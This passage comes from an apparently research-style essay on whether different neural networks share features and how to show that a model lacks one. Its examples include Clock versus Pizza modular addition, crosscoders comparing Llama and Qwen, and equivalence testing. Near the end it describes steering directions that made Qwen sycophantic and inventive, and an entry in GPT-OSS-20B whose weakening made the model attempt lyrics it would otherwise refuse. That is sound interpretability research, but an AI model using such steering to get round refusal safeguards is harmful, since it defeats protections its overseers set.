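| Separate SAEs on one model, with different seeds | 0.77 |
| Shared dictionary, with each model choosing its active entries alone | 0.79 |

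By this measure, different models compared using a shared dictionary agree about as well as one model compared with itself using two separate dictionaries. Using separate dictionaries could therefore account for most of the apparent difference in the first row.

How much weight this deserves depends on how flexible the encoders and decoders are. For a model with 2,048 dimensions, each encoder-decoder pair has about 134 million parameters, because every entry has its own read direction and write direction. The angles between these directions in one model need not resemble those in another. When Ognev and colleagues instead attached Gemma to Qwen3's activations through a single linear map, the median correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and the explained variance fell from 98 to 69 percent of what a separate SAE achieved.

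Their controls rule out several other explanations. Randomly pairing entries that fire about equally often gave correlations near zero, so the agreement does not come from firing rates. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data, the median correlation was still 0.72. Training also rewards reconstructing the other models' activations from each model's own. In an earlier version, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 without this reward, so much of the agreement does not depend on it.

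None of these controls uses a network known to lack the features. The obvious way to add one would be to attach a network with random weights and measure how much agreement remains. Some agreement probably would remain, since even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input.

The same feature can also have different effects in different models. Ognev and colleagues strengthened each of 280 shared entries and listed the 30 tokens that each model then favoured most. Two models typically shared only about a fifth of these tokens, though entries paired at random typically shared none. The comparison underestimates agreement because it counts translations as different tokens. For example, an entry for rock layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

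Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used smaller adapters. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and all the models share the nonlinear layers. They trained an SAE in this space on four models, then attached OLMo 2 without retraining the SAE. On the same text, OLMo 2 shared roughly 24 of its 32 active entries with each of the other models.

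But Kim and colleagues selected the models from nine candidates. They fitted a linear map between each candidate's activations and Llama's, then checked how often the map could pick out the right text from 4,096. Four models succeeded at least 98.6 percent of the time. The other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, succeeded at most 4.7 percent of the time, so the researchers excluded them. The results therefore show that compatible models can share a dictionary, but not whether the other five represent text differently.

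A linear fit can also fail because a few neurons have extreme values, and Ognev and colleagues were able to attach a smaller Gemma 3 model with their more flexible encoder. If extreme values are the cause, removing those neurons before fitting should raise the scores. If it doesn't, a real difference becomes more likely.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A more abstract description can also remove a difference, even one supported by positive evidence. The best-studied case is modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute *a* + *b* modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other used constant attention, which gives every token the same weight.

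Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles, with each number *t* at the angle *wt*. Here *w* is a whole number *k* of turns divided by 59, and each circle has its own *k*. The network with ordinary attention then multiplies the coordinates of *a* and *b* in a way that adds their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. The network with constant attention uses what they call the *Pizza* algorithm, which starts from the average of the two points:

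$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The average lies at half the angle of the sum, and the next layer doubles that angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by checking every possible input, without explaining how the layer does it. The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* these scores:

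$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\qquad\text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor gives the Pizza algorithm a weakness. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs average to the centre. A single circle therefore cannot tell them apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

The two algorithms should therefore produce different measurements. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average, so changing *a*'s point should affect the scores exactly as changing *b*'s does. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these two effects. They also measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, as a share of its variation over all pairs. This share should be low for Pizza.

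| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Variation left once *a* − *b* is fixed | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When only one circle was kept at a time in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. With one circle, this network's accuracy was 33 percent and fell to zero at certain differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 percent, while the other network's was still perfect.

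This evidence comes from testing a prediction that followed from each algorithm, which the network using the other algorithm violated. It does not depend on a failed match. A search for shared features might even have missed the difference, since both networks place their inputs on circles.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

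Because 59 is prime, it has no such cosets, but the network's neurons do something similar. For example, a neuron might respond to *x* with strength cos(2π · 17*x*/59), where 17 is one of the frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network. Since 7 × 17 = 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 to *x* turns the cosine's angle by only 1/59 of a circle. The neuron therefore responds most to 0, then to 7 and 52, then to 14 and 45, and positively to 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets that contain the right answer, and the network chooses the number with the most total support.

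This description also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, *K* of them keep every wrong answer's score more than δ*K* below the right one's, with probability at least ρ, when

$$K>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where *n* is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for *n* = 59 and seven for *n* = 590. In Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

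They do not dispute the measurements that separate Clock from Pizza, but they compare the two to versions of one search procedure that store their data differently. On this view, the two differ in implementation. That difference still matters to anyone who edits the networks, because removing circles damages the Pizza network but leaves the Clock network intact.

The abstract description could also have been wrong, since it would fail for a network that needed many more frequencies than the logarithm predicts. One-layer networks without trainable input vectors do learn all 29 possible frequencies for *n* = 59. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arrange the numbers along lines or other curves, and the description covers these only if their neurons still respond in waves. A still more abstract description, "computes *a* + *b* modulo 59", would fit every network that solves the task,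 so no such network could contradict it.

Whether two networks have the same feature depends on the level at which the feature is described. McCracken and colleagues renumber the inputs so that a neuron of any frequency looks like one of frequency 1, and neurons from all three kinds of network then have very similar response curves. But without the renumbering, a neuron with frequency 17 responds most to inputs 0, 7 and 52, while one with frequency 3 responds most to 0, 20 and 39. If a feature is a property of the input, these are different features, and networks with different frequencies share only the kind of feature they use, which is what weak universality claims.

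Work on a related task shows why the level needs its own evidence. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained to combine permutations under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and found that the networks used cosets instead of matrix multiplication. Both teams could say the networks shared one algorithm, but they disagreed about which one.

### Excuses that can fail

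A universality claim can therefore be refuted once it specifies which maps it allows and at what level it compares the networks. For example, network B may have no counterpart of A's base64 feature under any rotation but have one under a linear map. Researchers should choose the maps before they search, and estimate *m* and *f* for those maps. They can estimate *f* by running the search on networks with random weights, or on noise like McCann's.

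An explanation offered after a failed match should count only if it predicts something that could turn out false. For example, if network B has split the feature into several features, those should add up to the original, which seldom happened in Li's experiments.

Ognev and colleagues handled their own exceptions this way. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 entries seemed to belong to only one model. If the sample was too small, more text should reveal other models using them. In 100,000 tokens, 497 of them turned out to be shared, 593 fired too rarely to classify, and 305 still belonged to one model. Including entries that newly met the criterion, 1,144 then seemed specific to one model. Of these, 66 showed little or no correlation with the other models, perhaps because each model can activate only a limited number of entries at once. When the researchers removed this limit and looked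 at the raw responses, 41 of the 66 turned out to be shared and one responded weakly elsewhere, but 24 responded in only one model. Of those 24, 21 belonged to Gemma, whose activations are on a far larger scale than the others', so scale is a possible explanation that they could test next.

Each explanation that fails its test makes it more likely that the feature is absent. In the example with even odds, a failed match left a 62 percent chance that B lacks the base64 feature and a 38 percent chance that the search missed it. Suppose we divide the 38 percent equally among four explanations, each with a test that would find the counterpart 80 percent of the time if that explanation were right. If all four tests find nothing, the probability that B lacks the feature rises to 89 percent. If one of the four explanations has no test and the other three tests find nothing, it rises only to 80 percent.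 If the defender assigns the whole 38 percent to "some counterpart, in some form, under some map", it stays at 62 percent however many tests fail.

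## What a credible claim of non-universality must show

A researcher who thinks that network B lacks a feature can anticipate objections to the failed match by including in the study a check for each known way of missing a shared feature.

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The claim names the feature, the layers and the permitted maps | A counterpart in a layer nobody searched, or under a map chosen afterwards |
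| The same search finds known shared features of similar frequency and strength | A feature too rare or weak for the method, a poor alignment, too strict a cutoff |
| The search covers groups of entries, subspaces and several dictionaries | Splitting, merging, absorption, different axes, an entry that one dictionary left out |
| A probe on B's full activations does no better than on a control task | A feature spread over many units, or in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct |
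| Removing or adding the feature in B has no effect above a stated size | A feature that B uses in a form the search did not recognise |
| B behaves differently, or does the same job by another mechanism | Misses that nobody has thought of |
| The result holds in several networks of each kind | An accident of one training run |

### Stating what is absent

A claim that a feature is missing from network B should specify the property, the layers and the family of maps in advance. "B has no base64 feature" is too vague to test. A testable version is that no weighted sum of neurons in any layer of B's residual stream can tell base64 strings from other text better than a probe can by memorising tokens. If somebody later finds base64 in B with a nonlinear map, this claim still stands, because it covered only weighted sums. The separate claim that B represents base64 but never uses it requires a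 probe that succeeds and a causal test that finds no effect.

The choice of layers matters because two networks can differ at one layer and hardly at all at another. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared how the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B come to refuse a request. The score measured whether a model moves further towards refusing when harmful content is inserted than it moves back when that content is removed. At layer 16 the two models' scores differed by 1.03, which made Llama's refusals look easy to switch on and hard to switch off. But Llama settles on refusing before layer 16, and at layer 12 the scores differed by only 0.26.

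The researcher also has to show that A has the feature, since some dictionary entries may be artifacts. A's base64 entry should reappear in SAEs trained on A with other seeds, and removing it should worsen A's predictions on base64 strings. The size of that damage will also help the researcher decide what counts as a negligible effect in B.

### Testing the search on known features

A *positive control* here is a feature that the researcher already knows both networks have. The share of these controls that the search misses is an estimate of its miss rate *m*. The controls should resemble the base64 feature in frequency and strength, because a search that finds every common feature may still miss most rare ones.

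Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary is one possible source of rare controls. Among its entries that fired on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens, they picked out some whose 15 strongest examples were at the same places in the text for all four language models. Each of these entries responded to the same word or construction in every model, although the models split text into tokens differently. But using these entries as controls would overstate how well the search works, because Ognev and colleagues selected them for matching well.

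Planted features avoid this bias. Ognev and colleagues also built three synthetic models of different widths from the same 512 concepts. Their shared dictionary was as good at recovering the concepts as separate dictionaries matched afterwards, and recovery collapsed in a version that shared nothing. Researchers can set the frequency and strength of planted concepts exactly, but synthetic activations are tidier than real ones, so this estimate of *m* will probably be too low as well.

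A positive control can also reveal that a method doesn't work. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the directions behind refusal lie in the subspace that OLMo-3-7B uses for moral content. At the last token before the model's reply, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47 on membership in that subspace, while random directions with the same statistics as the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. A low score for refusal therefore couldn't have shown that its directions lie outside the subspace, because directions that belong there also scored low. The activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, which makes directions hard to tell apart.

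### A precedent from genomics

Geneticists have faced the same problem. Every group of related species has *lineage-specific genes*, for which a computer search finds no relatives in species outside the group. These genes may be new, as biologists have often concluded, or they may have old relatives that have changed too much for the search to recognise. In *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure*, Weisman, Murray and Eddy (2020) calculated for each gene how likely the search was to miss such a relative.

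Their model assumes that a gene changes at a constant rate. The expected similarity score between two relatives then falls exponentially with the evolutionary distance *t* between their species:

$$S(t)=L\,e^{-Rt},\qquad \sigma^2=L\,(1-e^{-Rt})\,e^{-Rt}$$

*L* depends mostly on the length of the gene's protein and *R* on how fast it changes. Weisman and colleagues estimated both numbers for each gene from the relatives that the search found in nearby species. They then extended the curve to the closest species outside the group and calculated the probability that a relative there would score high enough for the search to report it.

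For the yeasts, the search needed a score of about 37. If *Rt* = 1, a long protein with *L* = 400 has an expected score of 147, so the search would certainly find its relative. A short one with *L* = 80 has an expected score of 29 and a standard deviation of 4.3, so the search would succeed only about 4 percent of the time. A failed search is therefore strong evidence that no relative exists for the long protein, and almost no evidence for the short one.

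As a positive control, Weisman and colleagues applied the model to genes with known relatives outside the group. In every group of species, it predicted at least a 95 percent chance of detection for more than 97 percent of these genes. They then applied it to 155 genes found only in baker's yeast and its closest relatives. For 55 percent of these, the chance of detecting an outside relative was below 5 percent, so the failed search gave no reason to think they were new. The figure for 1,278 fruit fly genes was 46 percent.

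Only 25 of the yeast genes had a detection probability above 95 percent, which made them the best candidates for novelty. Weisman and colleagues searched for their relatives again with a more sensitive method, which looks only at the corresponding place on the other species' chromosomes. They found relatives for 12 of the 25, including *Spo13*, which the model had given an almost 100 percent chance of detection. The model covers only relatives that change at a steady rate, so the search can miss a gene that changed faster for a time even when its predicted chance of detection is high.

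Researchers who match features can also use a separate miss rate for each feature. They have no law like the exponential above, so they have to estimate the rate from controls or from statistics such as the crowding measure of Lim and colleagues. The 12 genes show why further searching can be needed even when the rate estimated from controls is low. That estimate includes only the kinds of miss that happen to the controls.

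### Searching for other forms

In the wider search, the researcher should try to predict A's base64 activation from several of B's entries together, and compare the subspace around A's entry with subspaces in B. The search should use SAEs with different seeds and sizes, including at least one trained on text with extra base64. Each addition raises the false match rate, so the researcher should measure it again on a copy of B with random weights.

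A linear probe for base64 at every layer of B, with a control task, then checks for anything the dictionaries missed. This is the most sensitive test in the list, but also the most likely to give a false positive, because it can detect information that B merely passes along.

### A causal test that could have found something

If B has a base64 feature, removing it should harm B's predictions on base64 strings. The most common way to remove a feature is to delete the single direction that a probe found, but this often leaves the information in the activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted such directions from small sequence models that tracked quantities like the depth of nested brackets. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy. In one case, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

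Suppose a network stores the answer *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* perfectly from the second copy. If later layers also read the second copy, the network's output doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network never needed *y*.

Jiang addresses this by deleting probe directions one after another until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting a random subspace of the same size. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy this way, compared with less than 3 percent for random subspaces. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so it would leave a nonlinearly encoded quantity intact.

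Causal tests can also miss real effects, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often this happens in two sizes of Pythia. For each of about 100 concepts per layer, the researchers removed the direction along which the model's score for the concept's token rises fastest, which should have damaged predictions of the concept. The test detected damage for every concept in layer 8 of Pythia-160M and for 79 percent in layer 4, but for only 55 percent in layer 16 of Pythia-410M and 7 percent in its layer 8. In that layer, 93 percent of the removals hurt predictions of the concept less than other predictions, so the removal had failed as a control. A null result from that layer would therefore not be evidence that a feature is absent.

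Activating a feature and removing it can also give different results. In the same study, removal supported 183 of 405 matched features, and activation supported 100 of the other 222. A researcher who wants to show that B lacks a base64 feature should therefore find no effect with either intervention.

### Stating a bound on the effect

An ordinary significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero. If the difference is not significant, the effect may be absent, or there may have been too little data to detect it. Researchers often conclude, without grounds, that the effect is absent, as Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests*. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, but a researcher can show that it is smaller than some stated size.

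*Equivalence testing* does this. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is δ or more, and the other the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes the logic as assuming an effect that is large enough to matter in one direction or the other, and refuting both assumptions. With a large sample and the usual 5 percent level, both tests succeed when

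$$\hat\theta+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat\theta-1.645\,\mathrm{SE}>-\delta$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated effect and SE its standard error. In other words, the 90 percent confidence interval has to lie entirely between −δ and δ.

Clinicians studying back pain use a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is the change at which patients say they feel slightly better. For a feature, the effect in A can supply the margin. Suppose that deleting base64 from A raises its prediction error on base64 strings by 0.40 per token. The researcher might call anything below a tenth of that negligible, which makes δ = 0.04. Three studies of B could then all estimate an effect of 0.01 and support different conclusions:

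| Amount of text | Standard error | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Smaller than 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.09 | Not significantly | Cannot tell |
| Medium | 0.012 | −0.01 to 0.03 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Very large | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Yes | Yes |

The small study gives a typical null result, which is compatible with an effect twice the margin. The very large study finds a real effect that is too small to matter, which happens often with language models because data are easy to collect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested models on more than 11,000 pairs of trials, makes the same point and reports the tightest margin its data support instead of fixing one beforehand. In the medium study above, that margin would be 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.012, or about 0.03.

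Reporting the tightest bound the data support avoids an arbitrary choice of margin, but it only rules out effects larger than that bound. It doesn't show that smaller effects are negligible, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains. That paper treats one of its own null results as inconclusive because the bound, 0.43 standard deviations, was too wide to be useful. For base64, it is better to set the margin δ from the effect in A before examining B, and to report the tightest bound as well.

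### Behaviour, rival mechanisms and repeated training

All the evidence so far comes from tests that failed to find the feature. A difference in behaviour would be positive evidence, and measuring it does not require a dictionary, a map or a probe. If B lacks the base64 feature and is otherwise as good a language model as A, it should predict the next token worse inside base64 strings and about equally well elsewhere. This difference alone would not show that B lacks the feature, since B could represent base64 and fail to use it.

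Evidence that network B uses a different mechanism is stronger than a failure to match A's feature, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed. Suppose B treats any long string without spaces as encoded data. It would then respond to hexadecimal strings, which use only 16 characters, just as it does to base64, while A would tell the two apart. Confirming this prediction would explain how B handles base64 without the feature, and a missed feature could not explain the result.

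Repeating the comparison on several networks of each kind helps separate a difference between the kinds from an accident of training. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, chance alone could decide which features a narrow network dropped. If five copies of A all have the base64 feature and five copies of B all lack it, the split is unlikely to be an accident. If both kinds were equally likely to learn the feature, and five of the ten networks had it, those five would all be copies of A only once in 252 times. With three copies of each kind, and three of the six networks having the feature, the chance would be 1 in 20.

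Showing that networks like B never learn the feature takes far more evidence. Even if all five copies lack it, up to 45 percent of such networks might still learn it, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that figure below 10 percent takes 29 copies. Comparing scores takes a similar number of runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compared two training methods with two runs of each and a margin of 0.01. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the result was inconclusive. Twelve runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 would be needed for the same chance if they differed by the observed 0.0056. Nobody trains large language models that many times, so claims about them will usually concern the particular networks compared.

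### The base64 search step by step

Suppose a researcher collects 100 features that A and B certainly share and that resemble base64 in frequency and strength, and plants another 100 in A only. The researcher runs every test on all 200 and, after each step, counts how many features of each kind have produced only negative results so far. The numbers below are invented, except for the 58 percent in the first row, which comes from the comparison of two SAEs on Pythia-160M.

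| Evidence so far | Chance of this evidence if B has the feature | Chance if B lacks it | Odds in favour of absence | Probability of absence, from even odds | Probability of absence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, average miss rate | 58% | 95% | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| The same search, miss rate from matched controls | 30% | 95% | 3.2 | 76% | 26% |
| Groups, subspaces and more dictionaries also find nothing | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 82% | 33% |
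| Probes in every layer also find nothing | 5% | 70% | 14 | 93% | 61% |
| Removing and adding the feature has no effect above δ | 3% | 65% | 22 | 96% | 71% |
| B predicts base64 much worse than A does | 0.3% | 39% | 130 | 99% | 94% |

The third column falls because every test sometimes reports a feature that B doesn't have. The probe does this most often, but it is still the most valuable of the tests that look for a counterpart because it finds three quarters of the shared features that the earlier tests missed. The last row assumes that poor prediction of base64 occurs in 60 percent of networks without the feature and in 10 percent of networks that have it but where every other test missed it. Prior beliefs matter until late in the process. Someone who began 90 percent confident that B had the feature would still think there was a 29 percent chance of it after the causal test.

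The tests are not independent, so multiplying their miss rates would badly overstate the case. Suppose that, used alone, the first search misses 30 percent of the controls, the wider search 40 percent, the probe 10 percent and the causal test 25 percent. Multiplying these rates gives 0.3 percent, and odds of 217 to 1 before the evidence from behaviour is included. But every test has trouble detecting a rare or weak feature, and the linear tests all miss a feature that B represents nonlinearly. Counting the controls that all the tests miss allows for this and gives 3 percent, hence odds of 22 to 1.

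Three misses among 100 controls give an uncertain estimate of the miss rate. The true rate could be 7 percent, which would reduce the odds to about 9 to 1. No real feature has yet gone through all these steps.

### Reserved entries for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken have made the fullest attempt so far. They compared the American model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Their crosscoder has 131,072 entries and reserves 5 percent of them, about 6,550, for each model. A reserved entry reads from and writes to only one model, so training can't turn it into a shared entry. They trained the crosscoder on middle-layer activations from 100 million pairs of tokens. When one model split "1989" into two tokens and the other didn't, they paired the last token of each version.

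The researchers chose the number of exclusive entries before training, so that number is not evidence of how many differences exist. To check whether those entries hold real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken built two synthetic models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, and randomly transformed the space of the second. Reserving entries recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false entries, which held shared concepts or nothing recognisable. The gain in recovery was largest when the crosscoder had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably true of real models.

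Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade because, in a safety audit, overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. For a claim of non-universality, the worse error is labelling a shared concept exclusive. The synthetic test is also lenient, because a linear map plus a shift relates the two models perfectly.

Their positive control on real models used directions for three behaviours in Llama, which they called evil, hallucinating and sycophantic. They found these directions without the crosscoder, and no single dictionary entry closely matched any of them (the highest cosine was 0.38). They expressed each direction as a combination of the ten most similar shared entries, rebuilt it from Qwen's versions of those entries, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Qwen then flattered the user or invented Nobel Prize winners much as Llama had. The shared part of the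 dictionary evidently aligns the two models, but we can infer little from three broad behaviours about the miss rate for narrow or rare features.

### Testing whether a feature transfers

Jiralerspong and Bricken also scored how exclusive a feature is in a way that bypasses the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate the feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction at increasing strengths, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Another language model, Claude, rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the two models changed in completely different ways. Reserved entries scored 5 more often than the most exclusive entries of an ordinary crosscoder.

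But a score of 5, the top score for exclusivity, is another failed match, and the paper's own examples suggest that such failures are common. One Llama entry responds to floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated direction, repeated phrases about "the user". The pair received a 5, but it is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands. The linear map probably translated the direction badly.

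Jiralerspong and Bricken also list a random sample of 12 entries with the top score, including hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. All 12 concern ordinary topics that the other model can surely handle. If none is a real absence, then, with 95 percent confidence, real absences make up at most about 22 percent of the entries with the top score.

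In both models, the entries reserved for exclusive features included some for hacking instructions, physical violence and attempts to bypass safety rules, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that one feature in one model may be spread over several in the other. They say that most of the exclusive features capture no meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend using the method to find candidates that researchers then verify.

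### Censorship, exceptionalism and copyright

Three of the candidates stand out because the models also behave differently. In Qwen, a reserved entry responds to text about dissent and human rights in China. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it defended the Chinese government's position when the researchers strengthened the entry and gave a more truthful account when they weakened it. Strengthening the entry during questions about other countries made Qwen talk about the Communist Party, so the entry doesn't represent propaganda in general.

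A Llama entry had a similar effect on claims of American superiority, though weakening it had no interpretable effect. An entry in GPT-OSS-20B controls copyright refusals. Weakening it made the model attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to write, and strengthening it made the model raise copyright concerns about a sandwich recipe.

All three had the top exclusivity score and almost no effect in the other model over 30 prompts. In the American case, for example, Qwen's rating never rose above the minimum. But a reserved entry has no direction in the other model, so the researchers presumably used the linear map to get the direction they added there. If so, this null result has the same weakness as the result for floating islands. The researchers also plot confidence intervals without defining how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

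The censorship entry appeared in all five crosscoders with reserved entries, which differed in random seed or in the share of entries reserved. The entry for American superiority appeared in four of the five. Narrower entries, such as one for the Falun Gong movement, appeared in only one crosscoder. These runs varied the dictionary but not the language models. The DeepSeek model also had a censorship entry, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so it is not an independent second case.

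| Requirement | Jiralerspong and Bricken |
|---|---|
| Claim names the feature, layers and maps | Yes: no linear analogue, in one middle layer of each model |
| Positive control of similar frequency and strength | Partly: synthetic concepts and three broad behaviours |
| Groups, subspaces, several dictionaries | Several dictionaries, but no search for groups or subspaces |
| Probe with a control task in the other model | No |
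| Null causal test with a bound | Null result, but no bound |
| Difference in behaviour or rival mechanism | Yes, for the three features above |
| Several networks of each kind | No |

Most of the support comes from the behavioural evidence, which justifies a narrower conclusion than "Llama lacks this feature". Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their claim concerns a representation, and that Llama may well be aware of the Chinese government's views. Llama lacks the tendency to adopt those views or to refuse the question. The copyright entry fits this reading too. Weakening it changed whether GPT-OSS-20B would attempt the lyrics, but the lyrics it produced were mostly invented, so the entry controls refusal rather than knowledge of the songs. These are differences in what the models do with a topic, and the models may still share all the concepts.

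A linear probe could test this directly. The researcher would train it on Llama's activations to distinguish text that states official Chinese positions from neutral text on the same subjects, and compare its performance with that on a control task. If the probe succeeds on new subjects, then Llama represents the property that Qwen's entry responds to. The feature would then be universal, but the circuit that connects it to the model's answers would not be.
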